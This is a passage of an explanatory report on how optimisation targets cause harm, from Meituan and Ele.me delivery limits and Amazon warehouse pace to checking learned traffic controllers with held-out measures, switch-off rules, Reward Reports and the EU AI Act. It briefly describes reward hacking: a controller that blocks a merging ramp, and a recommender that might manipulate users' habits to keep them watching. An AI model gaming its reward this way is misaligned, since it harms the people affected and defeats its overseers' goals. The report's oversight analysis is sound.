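The best-known account of such a loop comes from China, where two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, once controlled almost the whole food-delivery market. *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020) is Chuang's translation of a six-month investigation by the magazine Renwu. A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

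Some of that time may have come from better dispatching. Meituan's engineers wrote that their improvements let four riders do work that had needed five. But riders also described saving time in dangerous ways. One in Shanghai rode against the traffic on almost every order, which he thought saved five minutes each time. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law.

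Route planning could make a delivery time limit unrealistic even if no one sped. A video blogger who tried the job found that Meituan's app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and based the expected time on the shortest route. Riders who refused to ride against traffic therefore started with too little time.

Freelance riders lost half their fee if they were even one minute late. Full-time riders belonged to local stations, and too many late orders reduced the whole station's income, including the supervisor's. Riders usually paid for delays they could not control, such as a slow restaurant or a half-hour queue to enter a tower block.

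Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) calls this a vicious cycle, in which riders race to meet a target only to see it cut. The companies kept their formulas secret, so riders' accounts cannot show how much of the reduction came from software learning from the riders' speeding. The station manager remembered three notices from Meituan telling stations to speed up, which suggests managers made some of the cuts deliberately.

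### From eight extra minutes to paused countdowns

Both companies responded within a day or so of the article. Meituan promised riders eight more minutes per delivery, lower penalties and more time in bad weather. Ele.me let customers offer to wait an extra five or ten minutes, and critics complained that this passed the responsibility to customers.

*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces how the outcry influenced the law. In July 2021, seven government agencies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assign and assess deliveries, and to balance several factors instead. A separate regulation led both companies to file descriptions of their algorithms with the internet regulator.

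That September, Meituan explained how it set its limits, as Caixin Global's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reports. It calculated four times and used the longest:

1. a machine-learning estimate based on the order and on local supply and demand
2. a time based on the city's layout and traffic
3. a time based on how long each step usually takes, such as cooking and riding
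4. a time based mainly on distance

Taking the longest of the four times is a safeguard, because the learned model cannot push the limit below the other three. However, if Meituan calculated the usual ride time from past trips, speeding would shorten that estimate too. The explanation also left unclear whether riders would still get unsafe routes.

In December 2024, Meituan pledged to replace late penalties with positive incentives by the end of 2025 (TechNode, *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties*, 2024). Ele.me agreed in September 2025 to phase out its penalties (Sixth Tone, *Never Too Late*). By October 2025, both companies were testing systems without fines, and China Daily (2025) reports that Ele.me's trial deducted service points instead. If points affect a rider's later pay or access to orders, being late still costs the rider money, but less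 directly.

The change seems to have been incomplete in 2026. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reported the internet regulator as saying that platforms had "reduced or removed" penalties for late deliveries. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026), however, still described riders as being penalised for them.

Sixth Tone's article also describes a more direct remedy. On 31 July 2026, Meituan and its rival Taobao Flash began extending riders' delivery time limits in Suzhou by the time they spent at red lights. Meituan used to estimate this time from old data. It now combines live traffic-light data with the rider's location, direction and route. Trials followed in parts of Beijing and in other cities, and Meituan expected to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year.

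The platforms also agreed to assume an average speed of no more than 15 km/h when they estimate arrival times for customers. If the same cap applied to riders' time limits, speeding could no longer shorten the time allowed for the ride. Limits have become more flexible in bad weather. In Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), a rider in Tianjin said that orders with a 30-minute limit got about 50 minutes in heavy rain.

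Some protections work as constraints. After a rider's death caused an outcry in 2024, Meituan and Ele.me said they would force riders offline after excessively long shifts (Caixin Global, *China’s Food Delivery Giants to Introduce Mandatory Rest Breaks for Riders*, 2024). But many riders work for several platforms, so a rider forced offline by one could keep working for another unless the companies share their records.

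A national insurance scheme now covers injuries people suffer while carrying out platform orders, whether or not they have an employment contract. Riders pay nothing, and 34.59 million people had enrolled by the end of July 2026. The scheme moves some of the cost of a crash away from the injured rider. It would give a platform a reason to prevent crashes only if the platform's contributions rose with its injury rate.

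In October 2026, China's government published draft national rules on minimum pay, rest and arbitrary fines for gig workers, the first of their kind according to *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (Tang, 2026). By 10 November, 18 large delivery, ride-hailing and freight platforms had signed agreements on labour rules and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers (刘, 2026, *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warned that financial pressure and weak enforcement could limit the draft rules' effect.

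### Do deadlines or piece rates cause the crashes?

Riders also hurry because platforms pay them by the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery takes 30 minutes, including three minutes at red lights, and that another order is always waiting. A rider who runs the lights makes 2.22 deliveries an hour instead of two and earns 11% more. Pausing the countdown removes the risk of a late penalty, but riders would still earn more by running the lights. Riders might also use longer limits to carry more orders at once.

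Crash counts cannot separate the two causes. Shanghai police recorded 117 crashes involving parcel and food couriers in the whole of 2017 and 325, with five deaths and 324 injuries, in the first half of 2019 alone (TechNode (2019)). The industry was growing fast, and the figures do not show crashes per delivery or per kilometre.

Researchers have also compared cities before and after a platform arrived. *Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, a review of health effects, cites a study of 18 Chinese cities that found an average of 611 more road incidents and 51 more deaths per city each year. That death figure is hard to reconcile with the five deaths police counted in Shanghai in half a year, although the police included only crashes that involved couriers. *Algorithm driven delivery and urban traffic externalities* made a similar comparison using the gradual spread of China's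 largest platform and also found that crashes increased. These comparisons are stronger evidence than raw counts, but they can't separate the effects of more scooters, tight deadlines and pay per order, because a platform brings all three at once.

Hsu, Lee and Io Wong (2024), in *Time is money*, used drones to film motorcyclists at junctions with traffic lights in Taiwan. Uber Eats paid bonuses for completing a certain number of orders within a set period, and its riders consistently accelerated harder and weaved to the left more often than ordinary motorcyclists. Foodpanda paid more per order at busy times, and its riders weaved to the right more often, particularly during those hours. The design of a bonus seems to affect when and how people take risks. But the two companies' riders may differ in other ways, bonus hours are also the busiest hours, and the study did not test time limits.

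*Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 sources. It calls the path from platform rules to time pressure, fatigue, risky riding and injury a "plausible inference", because most studies surveyed riders only once and relied on their own reports. Long hours also make this link harder to establish. In one survey in Guangzhou, the typical rider worked 63 hours a week.

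New York City instead changed how delivery workers were paid, introducing a minimum rate in December 2023 that started at $17.96 an hour before tips. Some workers said this let them ride more safely, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Workers Say New Minimum Wage Lets Them Ride Safely* (2024). But an hourly minimum also gives platforms a reason to limit paid hours and fit more deliveries into each one. Fortune (2024) reported that platforms limited workers' hours. Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings* cites an industry group's figure that deliveries per hour later rose by 58%. Shorter waits between orders could explain the rise, even if workers rode no faster. Crash rates per delivery would be a better test of safety than workers' impressions.

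The red-light trials in China change the time limit without changing the pay per order, so researchers could use them to study the effect of deadlines separately from pay. They could compare how often riders run red lights in cities that adopt the system early and in cities that adopt it late, as long as they account for other rule changes.

A regulator may not need to know how much each cause contributes, since the platform controls both. *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries* models a government that can fine drivers, platforms or both. In the model, fining the platform reduces risky driving more, because the platform then promises customers more realistic delivery times. If the government fines drivers instead, the platform may raise their pay per order to compensate, which gives them another reason to speed. These results come from a theoretical model illustrated with data from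 a Chinese platform, not from a law in operation.

### Work pace in Amazon's warehouses

Handheld scanners in warehouses can record each item a worker picks or packs, so managers can measure pace much more precisely than strain. In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, reported that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. This comparison does not isolate the effect of pace, since warehouses also differ in the goods they handle and the equipment they use.

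The committee's more direct evidence came from Amazon's internal research. One project, Soteria, found a connection between the speed of work and injuries. Another, Elderwand, estimated how many times a worker could repeat the same movements in a shift before the risk of injury rose. The committee said that Amazon's own teams had proposed changes and that the company had rejected them because of their effect on productivity or customers.

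Amazon called the report selective and outdated. It said that a second internal team had found Soteria's analysis invalid, and that the company's injury rate had improved since 2019. It also noted that Washington state's appeals board had cancelled inspectors' citations against it for a hazardous pace of work. The board's decision weakens the claim that regulators had proved the pace unsafe, but it does not show that pace has no effect on injuries. A trial that lowered the target rate in randomly chosen warehouses would give much better evidence about that effect.

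The injury rate is also a proxy, because US employers generally have to record a work injury only if it needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal work. The committee accused Amazon's on-site clinics of delaying outside treatment, which could keep injuries out of the figures. Amazon denied under-reporting.

### Pay that changes with each trip

Algorithms also set pay. A ride-hailing company can calculate the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so a driver may not know how the company reached an offer. In a 2025 study, Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford analysed 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers in the UK. They found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing there in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%, and many drivers earned less per hour after inflation.

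Uber disputed the figures. The drivers had volunteered their data, and the study compared pay before and after the change without a comparison group of similar drivers still on the old system. The study is therefore better evidence that these drivers' pay fell than that the algorithm caused the whole fall.

Pay could develop a feedback loop like the one in delivery times. If a company based its offers on what drivers had accepted before, each driver who took a low offer would help to lower the next one. A driver who refused would lose a fare and have little influence on the model.

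### How workers respond

Workers can have more influence if they act together. In 2019, ride-hailing drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, D.C., regularly turned off their apps together a few minutes before a flight landed. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then turned their apps back on to get the higher fares. The tactic depended on trust, because anyone who logged on early could take a fare before the others. Power companies can similarly raise prices by withholding capacity.

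Strikes put pressure on the company rather than the algorithm. Global Voices' *Hong Kong workers strike against the algorithmic exploitation of Keeta* (2025) reports that about 270 riders for Keeta, Meituan's service in Hong Kong, stopped work in May 2025 over falling pay. Sheehan and Du note that police in mainland China detained delivery workers who tried to organise strikes independently.

Other responses are individual, and some make the data less accurate. Chuang's translation describes riders who avoided a penalty by marking orders as delivered while they were still waiting for the lift. This made deliveries look faster than they were, which could have shortened later time limits. Meituan also carried out random checks in which riders had five minutes to photograph themselves in uniform. Some riders passed by using photographs of colleagues that they had saved in advance.

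Riders responded to official scoring in the same way. In Shanghai's Pudong district, police made them wear numbered vests and gave them penalty points for offences. Riders who reached 36 points lost their registration or their job. Riding without a vest carried 12 points, running a red light six and riding against the traffic three. During the day, over 70% of riders wore the vest, but some still broke traffic laws, since each offence carried fewer points than riding without the vest. Far fewer wore it after dark, when the officers' shift ended.

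Apps can also discourage people from resting. In *Delivery app workers*, a study in Brazil, riders stayed logged in while they ate because they feared penalties for going offline. A platform that used time online to measure willingness to work would have counted these breaks.

### Laws on targets and automated decisions

Some laws limit the targets that employers can set. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and has banned quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. An inspector can check whether a quota follows these rules, but one that does could still cause injuries from repeated movements.

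The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is broader. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its requirements into national law. Platforms must explain their automated systems to workers, have people oversee the systems, and assess the risks to workers' safety and health. They must not use the systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers. The directive doesn't define undue pressure in minutes or deliveries, so regulators and courts will have to decide when a time limit is too short. They will need records of how workers met the limit as well as how often.

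## Checking an objective before and after deployment

A delivery platform that tracked how often riders ran red lights, as well as how fast they delivered, could have noticed the harm caused by its time limits much sooner. It helps to choose such measures before a controller starts running, because afterwards people are tempted to pick the ones that improved.

Researchers have drawn up two useful lists of what can go wrong, one based on the choices designers make and the other on the problems engineers run into.

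### Four design choices and their risks

In their 2022 paper, Gilbert and colleagues link each of four design choices to a typical risk.

| Design choice | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead to plan | A self-driving car that plans too briefly brakes hard at stop signs; one that plans for miles ahead may crawl to save fuel | Inappropriate flow of information |
| What to reward | An agent rewarded for getting closer to a goal goes around a maze instead of through it | Reward hacking |
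| What to observe and control | A car tracks its distance from other vehicles but not where pedestrians are looking | Regulatory capture |
| Whether several agents learn together | Trading algorithms react to one another, as in the "flash crash" of 2010 | Goodhart's law |

Planning further ahead requires more information, so a traffic controller that plans whole journeys might need to know where each driver is going. Information flows inappropriately if it reaches people who would not normally have it. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. Gilbert and colleagues use the term for a related problem, in which one company's system becomes so dominant that public agencies redesign the roads around what its sensors can detect.

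They then name reward hacking as the main risk for social media, regulatory capture for vehicle transport, and Goodhart's law for energy. The arguments for these choices vary in strength.

The social media argument is the most complete. A recommender that plans further ahead could learn to recognise when someone is about to leave and keep them watching by changing their habits, without showing them anything they value more. Gilbert and colleagues cite complaints about YouTube and Facebook, but those platforms mostly used simpler prediction models, so their claim about reinforcement learning is a forecast. The example also fits Goodhart's law, because video makers may produce more outrageous material once they know what the recommender favours.

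The argument about transport is a thought experiment in which one company's self-driving cars cover a whole city. Gilbert and colleagues support it by quoting Andrew Ng, a board member of a self-driving company, who suggested working with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI to handle rare behaviour. They also note that pedestrians gave up much of the street when cars first arrived. This makes the risk plausible, but they do not identify an agency that has redesigned its roads for a learned controller. The argument also fits privately owned fleets better than the speed-limit signs near Nashville, which a state agency runs. The problem on the simulated merging road was reward hacking.

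Gilbert and colleagues mostly assert the energy assignment, and they acknowledge that physics largely determines where electricity flows. Their main example is the 2016 blackout in South Australia, when bad weather and low wind output left the state short of power. The system drew more from neighbouring Victoria, which overloaded the connecting line and cut South Australia off. Some companies had behaved in ways the market's designers did not expect, partly because the rules for abnormal conditions were unclear. But the account involves no learned controller, and no measure that anyone had learned to exploit. The paper mills in Maine and JP Morgan's power plants are much better examples of Goodhart's law. In both, the risk comes from paying people according to a measure they can influence, so it applies to electricity markets but hardly to a chiller plant.

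### Nine engineering obstacles

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. One way to sort them is by whether they would remain if the engineers had a perfect objective.

| Obstacle | Would it remain? |
|---|---|
| Learning from an old controller's records | Yes |
| Learning from little live data | Yes |
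| Many possible situations and actions | Yes |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Yes |
| Deciding quickly enough | Yes |
| Delays in sensors, equipment or rewards | Yes |
| Respecting safety limits | Partly: nobody would have to list them, but the controller would still have to learn to obey them |
| Explaining decisions to operators | Partly: operators would still want to understand failures, but would not need explanations to spot a wrong objective |
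| Unclear or competing goals | No |

Six of the nine are therefore problems of learning, which better algorithms could in principle solve. Better algorithms would help less with the goals and limits. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that operators often take safety limits for granted and never state them. Breaches are also rare in the records, so software cannot easily infer the limits. Owners are often unclear about what they want to optimise, and discover other measures they care about only after a controller has started to improve the first.

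The list has no separate item for people's strategic responses or for harm outside the measurement boundary. Adapting the controller to a strategic response, as an engineer might for any changing condition, can make the problem worse. For example, a delivery platform that shortened its time limits because riders were speeding would push them to speed more.

### Keeping a measure out of the reward

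Gilbert and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour that the reward does not include. A city could do this in five steps:

1. Choose a measure of the controller's purpose that is not in the reward.
2. Record it under the existing controller.
3. Decide on the worst acceptable value.
4. Measure it again under the new controller, with different sensors if possible.
5. Avoid using it to train the controller or to choose between versions.

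On the merging road, the longest time any car spends on the ramp would be a good check, because it rises sharply when the controller blocks the ramp.

The fifth step is hard to follow because the measure may contain the information that engineers need to repair the reward, or to infer the weights of a hidden objective, as Al Rafi and colleagues did in simulation. Engineers who use it this way would then need a new measure to check the result.

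Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for each part of the reward and each group of people. Suppose 95 drivers and five pedestrians use a junction. A new controller cuts the drivers' average wait from 30 seconds to 25 but doubles the pedestrians' average wait from 40 seconds to 80. The overall average still falls, from 30.5 seconds to 27.75.

Engineers can also remove one term from the reward at a time and see how the behaviour changes, which may show that a term has too much influence. Gilbert and colleagues warn that several versions may still work equally well technically while serving different purposes. Somebody then has to decide which purpose the controller should serve.

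A separate measure can miss a failure if it shares a fault with the reward. For example, the Nashville signs seemed more accurate when researchers judged them with the radar that supplied their inputs than with cameras.

### Looking beyond the measurement boundary

To find displaced harm, somebody has to measure effects on the places and people that the objective leaves out. Before installing a new traffic controller, a city could list the streets that might receive extra cars, then count traffic for several months on those streets and on similar streets elsewhere. Without those counts, the city could end up in a dispute like Leonia's over what caused any later congestion.

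Residents can report problems that nobody thought to measure, but some complain more readily than others, so complaints are an imperfect guide. In Los Gatos, one person complained repeatedly, while others may have put up with the traffic without writing in.

This kind of monitoring is weakest when harm is spread thinly or develops slowly. If a controller moves traffic onto a hundred streets, the increase on each may be too small to detect. If easier driving persuades people to live further from work, the extra traffic may arrive years after the monitoring ends.

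### Hard constraints and penalty weights

In its usual mathematical form, a constrained problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every constraint k,

where R is the return from policy π, Cₖ is how much the policy breaches constraint k, and Vₖ is the most the owner will accept. A penalty instead combines task and limits into one number. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, tested the formula

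reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of limits respected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller can choose between three policies. The last three columns show the reward for different values of α.

| Policy | Task reward | Limits respected, out of 3 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 2.0 | **1.01** | 1.45 | 1.89 |
| Careful | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.83 | **1.75** | 2.67 |
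| Almost idle | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.39 | 1.55 | **2.71** |

The controller constantly breaks one of the limits if they carry too little weight, and hardly does its job if they carry too much. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found a similar pattern with two learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to walking like a human. The agents quickly began to respect the limits as the weight on them rose, but too much weight quickly harmed performance on the task.

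A constraint avoids the need to choose α, but its wording still matters. If a cooling plant may exceed its temperature limit for an average of one minute an hour over a day, the controller could use the whole allowance in a single 24-minute breach. If the owner would accept small breaches in return for a large saving but cannot say how many, engineers can train policies for a range of allowances and let the owner compare the costs.

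Constraints can't protect a limit that nobody has written down or one that depends on a faulty sensor, and neither can safety guards like those on the Nashville signs. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise against relying on a backup controller to catch a policy's mistakes, even where one exists.

### From advice to control

Google's data centre software first advised human operators and took direct control of the cooling two years later. A cautious handover could have five stages:

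1. Estimate from old records how the new policy would have performed.
2. Run it in shadow mode, where it records its decisions without carrying them out.
3. Let it advise people who decide what to do.
4. Give it control at one site, within a narrow range, and alternate it with the old controller.
5. Widen the range and add sites.

One way to make the first estimate is to reweight the records. If the old controller chose an action 10% of the time in some situation, and the new policy would choose it 40% of the time, each recorded outcome of that action counts four times. Over ten such decisions in a row, the weight grows to 4¹⁰, or about a million, so a few lucky sequences can dominate the estimate. If the old controller never tried an action, the records contain no outcomes of that action to reweight.

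Shadow mode can reveal software crashes and absurd decisions, but not how the equipment or the public would respond to the new policy. When the software advises operators, it does affect the real system, but they may reject its worst suggestions, so a good record may partly reflect their judgement. If operators come to trust the software and stop checking its suggestions, they will no longer catch the bad ones.

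A small trial can miss problems that appear only at scale. On the merging road, for example, the controller blocks the ramp only in heavier traffic. A trial can also miss rare failures. A controller with a one in 90 chance of failing on any given day has a 37% chance of completing a 90-day trial without a failure.

### When to switch it off

A rule for switching off a learned controller should specify the measure, the threshold, who makes the decision and what takes over. For example, if the wait for drivers on a side street exceeds five minutes twice in one day, the duty engineer returns the junction to its fixed timetable. The learned controller stays off until somebody has found the cause.

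A very sensitive threshold causes false alarms. If chance alone triggers it on 1% of days at each junction, a city with 20 junctions would have about 73 a year, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

Engineers can miss slow changes if they compare each period only with the one before. If a delivery limit shrinks by 5% each round, an alarm set for a 10% change will never go off. Comparing each limit with the original would trigger the alarm in the third round.

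A switch-off rule is also little use against harm that happens faster than people can react, such as a blackout. Switching off the learned controller may even make things worse if nobody has maintained the fallback, for example by updating the old timetable or practising manual control.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues propose a document called a Reward Report to keep these decisions in one place. Their 2023 template covers what the system optimises, which measures people monitor outside the reward, who might be affected, how they can object, and which events should trigger a review. A changelog records each later change and the reason for it, because some effects appear only after a system has been running for a while.

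Their traffic example is hypothetical. A learned controller recommends speeds to self-driving cars near a motorway exit in Oakland, California, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Its reward is

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − h, 0),

where v is the average traffic speed in metres per second and h is each self-driving car's gap to the car in front, in seconds. The constant 25 rewards the controller for keeping the simulation running, since a crash ends it. The gap penalty is weak. A car that follows only half a second behind another costs 0.05, the same as slowing the traffic by about 0.1 mph. The controller therefore has to learn not to tailgate mainly from simulated crashes.

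The report then follows the system through several revisions:

1. The cities of Oakland and Berkeley gain the right to review and contest its performance every six weeks.
2. Real traffic improves less than the simulation predicted. Engineers check their model of human drivers, find that it matches the data, and instead lengthen the simulated stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres.
3. They notice that the controller holds up diesel vehicles, and start to monitor how many get through.
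4. Residents of neighbouring Emeryville complain about new traffic. The authorities set up a task force on diesel vehicles, but have not yet solved the problem.

The measures kept outside the reward include the longest time any vehicle spends in the controlled area, which would have exposed the blocked ramp on the merging road. But the traffic measures cover only the controlled road, so they could not have revealed the extra cars in Emeryville. One proposed solution is to restrict diesel vehicles on Emeryville's residential streets. That would change the traffic to suit the controller, a danger Gilbert and colleagues call regulatory capture.

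They also wrote reports on three real systems: Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the film recommender MovieLens and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. They worked with BlenderBot's designers but could not find out how often Meta planned to retrain it. Others can contribute to their public collection of reports, but they wrote all four examples in the paper themselves. The examples therefore show that researchers can fill in the template, but not that an operator would keep a report up to date or change a controller because of it.

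### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union will make some of these checks compulsory. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treats certain safety components as high-risk, including those used to manage road traffic or supply water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A controller for variable speed limits would probably qualify, since a wrong limit could cause a crash, but software that places a battery's bids in an electricity market probably would not.

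Companies that supply high-risk systems must:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- use suitable data and test for accuracy and robustness
- keep technical documentation and make the system log events automatically
- design it so that people can oversee it and stop it safely
- report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

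Organisations that use the systems must monitor them, assign competent people to oversee them, and suspend them if they appear to pose a serious risk.

The technical documentation must explain what the system is designed to optimise for, much like a Reward Report. But suppliers keep it for regulators and do not have to publish it. The Act also requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, but this requirement does not apply to critical infrastructure. A city could therefore comply without assessing how the system affects the rights of people whose streets receive extra traffic.

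These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows these standards can presume it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act, but by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

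*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment mainly delayed the rules and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Until December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will not require a European city that installs a learned traffic controller to carry out any of these checks.
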